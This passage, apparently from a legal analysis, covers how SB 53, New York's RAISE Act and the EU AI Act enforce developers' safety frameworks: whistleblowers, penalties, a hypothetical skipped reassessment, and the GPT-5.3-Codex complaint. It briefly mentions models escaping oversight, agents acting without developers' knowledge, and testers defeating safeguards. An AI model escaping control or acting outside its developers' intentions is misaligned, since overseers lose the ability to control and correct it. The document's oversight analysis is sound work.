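The state laws also do little to preserve evidence. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years, but neither statute imposes a general duty to keep test results or records of decisions. A company could delete last year's monthly test scores without breaking the five-year rule, although general rules on preserving evidence would apply once it expected a lawsuit.

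Internal-use summaries might reveal that a company has stopped assessing the risk from its own use of a model. But companies send them to Cal OES and the DFS office, while the attorneys general are responsible for seeking penalties when a company breaks its framework. Under the New York State Senate's text, the DFS office must consider passing summaries to the Attorney General. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass on incident reports and employees' reports but does not mention passing on the summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. California's Attorney General could argue that an investigator has such a need.

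From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly report on critical safety incidents for the legislature and the Governor. The information will be anonymised and aggregated, so the report might show that incidents are becoming more common but is unlikely to show that a particular company ignored one.

### Employees who report a skipped reassessment

Someone who should have worked on a reassessment is the person most likely to know that it was skipped. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the statute, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk.

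The first ground is easier to use when the company has made a clear promise in its framework. A company that breaks its framework violates SB 53, so the employee doesn't need to show that anyone is in danger. If the framework makes no such promise, she would usually have to rely on the second ground, which requires much more than evidence that an assessment is out of date.

A large developer must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. It must give the employee who made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report.

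If the company fires the employee, she must show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired her anyway. A court may award her legal fees. Other staff, such as a salesperson who overhears the testers talking, aren't covered by these rules but keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law.

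From 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the Governor anonymised, aggregated information about the reports each year, and must not publish anything about individual reports. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so an employee in New York would have to rely on other laws.

In Europe, the AI Office has opened a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with model providers. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it has also opened a channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. Even if those companies cannot see the Model Report, they may notice that a model has changed and that they have received no new safety information. Reporting this would give the AI Office a useful lead.

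### Powers and penalties

| Law | Who can act | Maximum financial penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | New York's Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| RAISE Act | DFS office | $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected disclosure statement, plus unpaid fees |

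*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) gives the maximum European fine as €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A $1 million penalty would be only 0.005% of $20 billion in revenue, probably less than a thorough reassessment would cost.

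The Commission's other powers may matter more than fines. It can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission describes technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a provider's practices with it, as "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers when the dialogues are not enough. A company that missed a reassessment by a few weeks would therefore probably receive questions before it faced a fine.

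Neither state law gives a regulator the power to test a model. Their penalty sections provide only for monetary penalties, so a company could pay without redoing the assessment. An attorney general who wanted a court to order changes would need to rely on another law, as California's attorney general has done in his lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack.

It is unclear how a court would count violations. Suppose a company promises to repeat an assessment every month and misses six in a row. If each miss is a separate violation, the maximum penalty is $6 million in California and $16 million in New York, where the first violation carries up to $1 million and each of the other five up to $3 million. If the court treats the six misses as one continuing violation, the maximum is $1 million in either state.

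Both penalty sections apply only to large frontier developers. For example, smaller developers must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but these penalties don't apply if they do. Members of the public cannot sue under the RAISE Act, and in California only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty.

### Which case would be easiest to prove?

A company called Spruce has signed the Code and is a large developer under both state laws. Its published framework says: "If outside testers get past a released model's biological safeguards in more than 5% of attempts, we will repeat our biological risk assessment within 45 days."

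Spruce releases a model in March 2027, when testers succeed in 1% of attempts. On 3 May an independent evaluator reports a success rate of 12%. A week later, Spruce's managers decide to adjust the filter and postpone the assessment until they have a new model. The deadline of 17 June passes. On 1 September Spruce writes on its website that it has "completed every assessment our framework requires". In October one of its testers goes to California's Attorney General.

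| Claim | What the regulator must show | Spruce's most likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Spruce broke its framework (SB 53, RAISE Act) | The promise, the 12% result and the missed deadline | The evaluator's method was not the kind of test the promise covered |
| Spruce made a false statement (SB 53, RAISE Act) | The September statement was materially false or misleading | Whoever wrote it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to believe it |
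| Spruce failed to reassess (Code, Article 55) | Spruce had reasonable grounds to doubt its justification and did not act within a reasonable time | Its other safeguards still made the risk acceptable |

The first claim is the easiest to prove, because the framework is public, the evaluator can provide its email, and the tester can say that nobody repeated the assessment. As with Birch's missed deadline, it does not matter whether the model was dangerous. Adjusting the filter is no defence, because the developer promised to repeat the assessment.

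The false-statement claim depends more on what people at Spruce knew. An employee who wrote the sentence without asking the testers may have been sincere but was probably not reasonable, and the exemption requires both. If the managers also approved the statement, the minutes of their meeting would make the case much stronger.

This claim does not require a promise to reassess. If Spruce had made no such promise but had said in September that its biological assessment was "up to date", the Attorney General could use the May result to challenge that statement.

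The European claim is the hardest to prove because it requires a judgment about risk. Suppose Spruce's Model Report relied on three safeguards and the evaluator defeated only one, the filter. Spruce could argue that the result did not materially undermine its justification. The Commission would have to examine how much the justification depended on the filter, then decide when Spruce became aware of the problem and how long a reassessment should have taken. If Spruce had stated in the Model Report that its justification would fail at a 5% success rate, the case would be nearly as simple as the American one.

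A fine would also require a breach of the AI Act itself, and the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Spruce might argue that departing from the Code is likewise not conclusive evidence of a breach, and that it had assessed the risk adequately in some other way. That argument would be awkward for a company that had told the AI Office it relied on the Code, especially if it had done no other assessment.

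The Commission, however, has better ways to gather evidence. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, according to Mondaq, it can require a provider to produce the information needed to demonstrate compliance. The Commission must still prove a breach, but the company has to explain itself first. If Spruce falsely replied that it had completed the assessment, it could be fined for giving misleading information, whatever the Commission concluded about the model. If it had no record of the managers' decision, it would have to explain why.

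### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mätzler's date may be more reliable, because he is a lawyer and writes that his firm represents model providers and saw the AI Office's approach first-hand. He adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

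The questions about outside testing and monitoring matter most here, because those activities are the most likely to reveal that a reassessment is due. The Commission also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, but those requests are unrelated to reassessment. A high number of requests is therefore weak evidence that the Commission is checking risk assessments.

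The investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic reported in the press in October seems to have consisted of information requests rather than a formal case. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters on 9 November that information requests always come first and that it was "also possible" to start investigations.

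She also said that the AI Office had sent the two companies further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had corrected their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The last question is the closest to one about reassessment, but a company could answer it by describing stronger test environments, without saying whether its earlier risk assessments were still sound.

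Virkkunen acknowledged that the companies had sent incident reports but said the Commission still lacked complete information. It had learned of some incidents from the press, and the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The AI Office is less likely to notice a missing reassessment if it does not know about the event that should have triggered one.

An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the AI Act during testing, but would apply it if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree with this interpretation, so a company might challenge it in court before the Commission could penalise the company for such an incident.

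A lack of staff may constrain the AI Office as much as legal limits do. The office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act in the European Parliament, considers that far too few. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Not all of the current staff do that work, so the shortfall is larger than the difference between the two figures.

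Regulators can also have trouble getting access to models. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders. The Commission is now building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would help it check a company's claim that an old assessment is still accurate, if it can get the model.

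### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known allegation that a developer broke its own framework concerns missing safeguards rather than a skipped reassessment. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as having "High" cyber capability. Fortune reported that month that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of violating SB 53. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required models at that level to have safeguards against acting against their developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had released this model without them.

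OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded. OpenAI interpreted it as requiring the safeguards only if a model with high cyber capability could also work independently over long periods, and did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex could. The company said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

Publication helped in this dispute because The Midas Project could compare the framework with what OpenAI had published about the model, without inside information. The group could not have done the same for a skipped reassessment of an older model, because OpenAI would not have had to publish anything.

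It also shows that a breach of a framework is easy to prove only if the framework is clear. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks. If courts accepted any plausible reading a developer offered, vague drafting would protect the developer both when it decided whether to act and when the Attorney General asked why it had not. A court could reduce the incentive to draft vaguely by asking how an informed reader would have understood the promise when the developer published it.

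The allegation is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law. California's November lawsuit against the company was about a different matter, the Hugging Face attack.

### Would outside audits help?

By contrast, Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, so someone outside the company will look for breaches without waiting for a tip.

An outside evaluator testing the model might find that Spruce's filter fails in 12% of attempts but never learn whether Spruce acted on the result. An auditor of this kind would compare the result with Spruce's framework and ask for the assessment that was due on 17 June. California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but neither state requires them to hire anyone to check whether they have kept their promises.

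The Code comes somewhat closer. Signatories must make someone responsible for assuring the board, or a similar independent body, that their risk management is adequate. One way to comply is to support that person with an internal audit function or an equivalent, and with outside assurance where appropriate, so an outside audit is not always necessary. A board that received an honest report could order a missed reassessment before the AI Office heard about it.

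How much an audit reveals will depend on the auditor's independence and access to records. If Spruce chose which documents to hand over, it could leave out the evaluator's email, and the auditor might never know that a deadline had existed. Even with full access, an auditor who visited in January 2028 would discover the missed deadline about seven months late, and people would have been using the model in the meantime.
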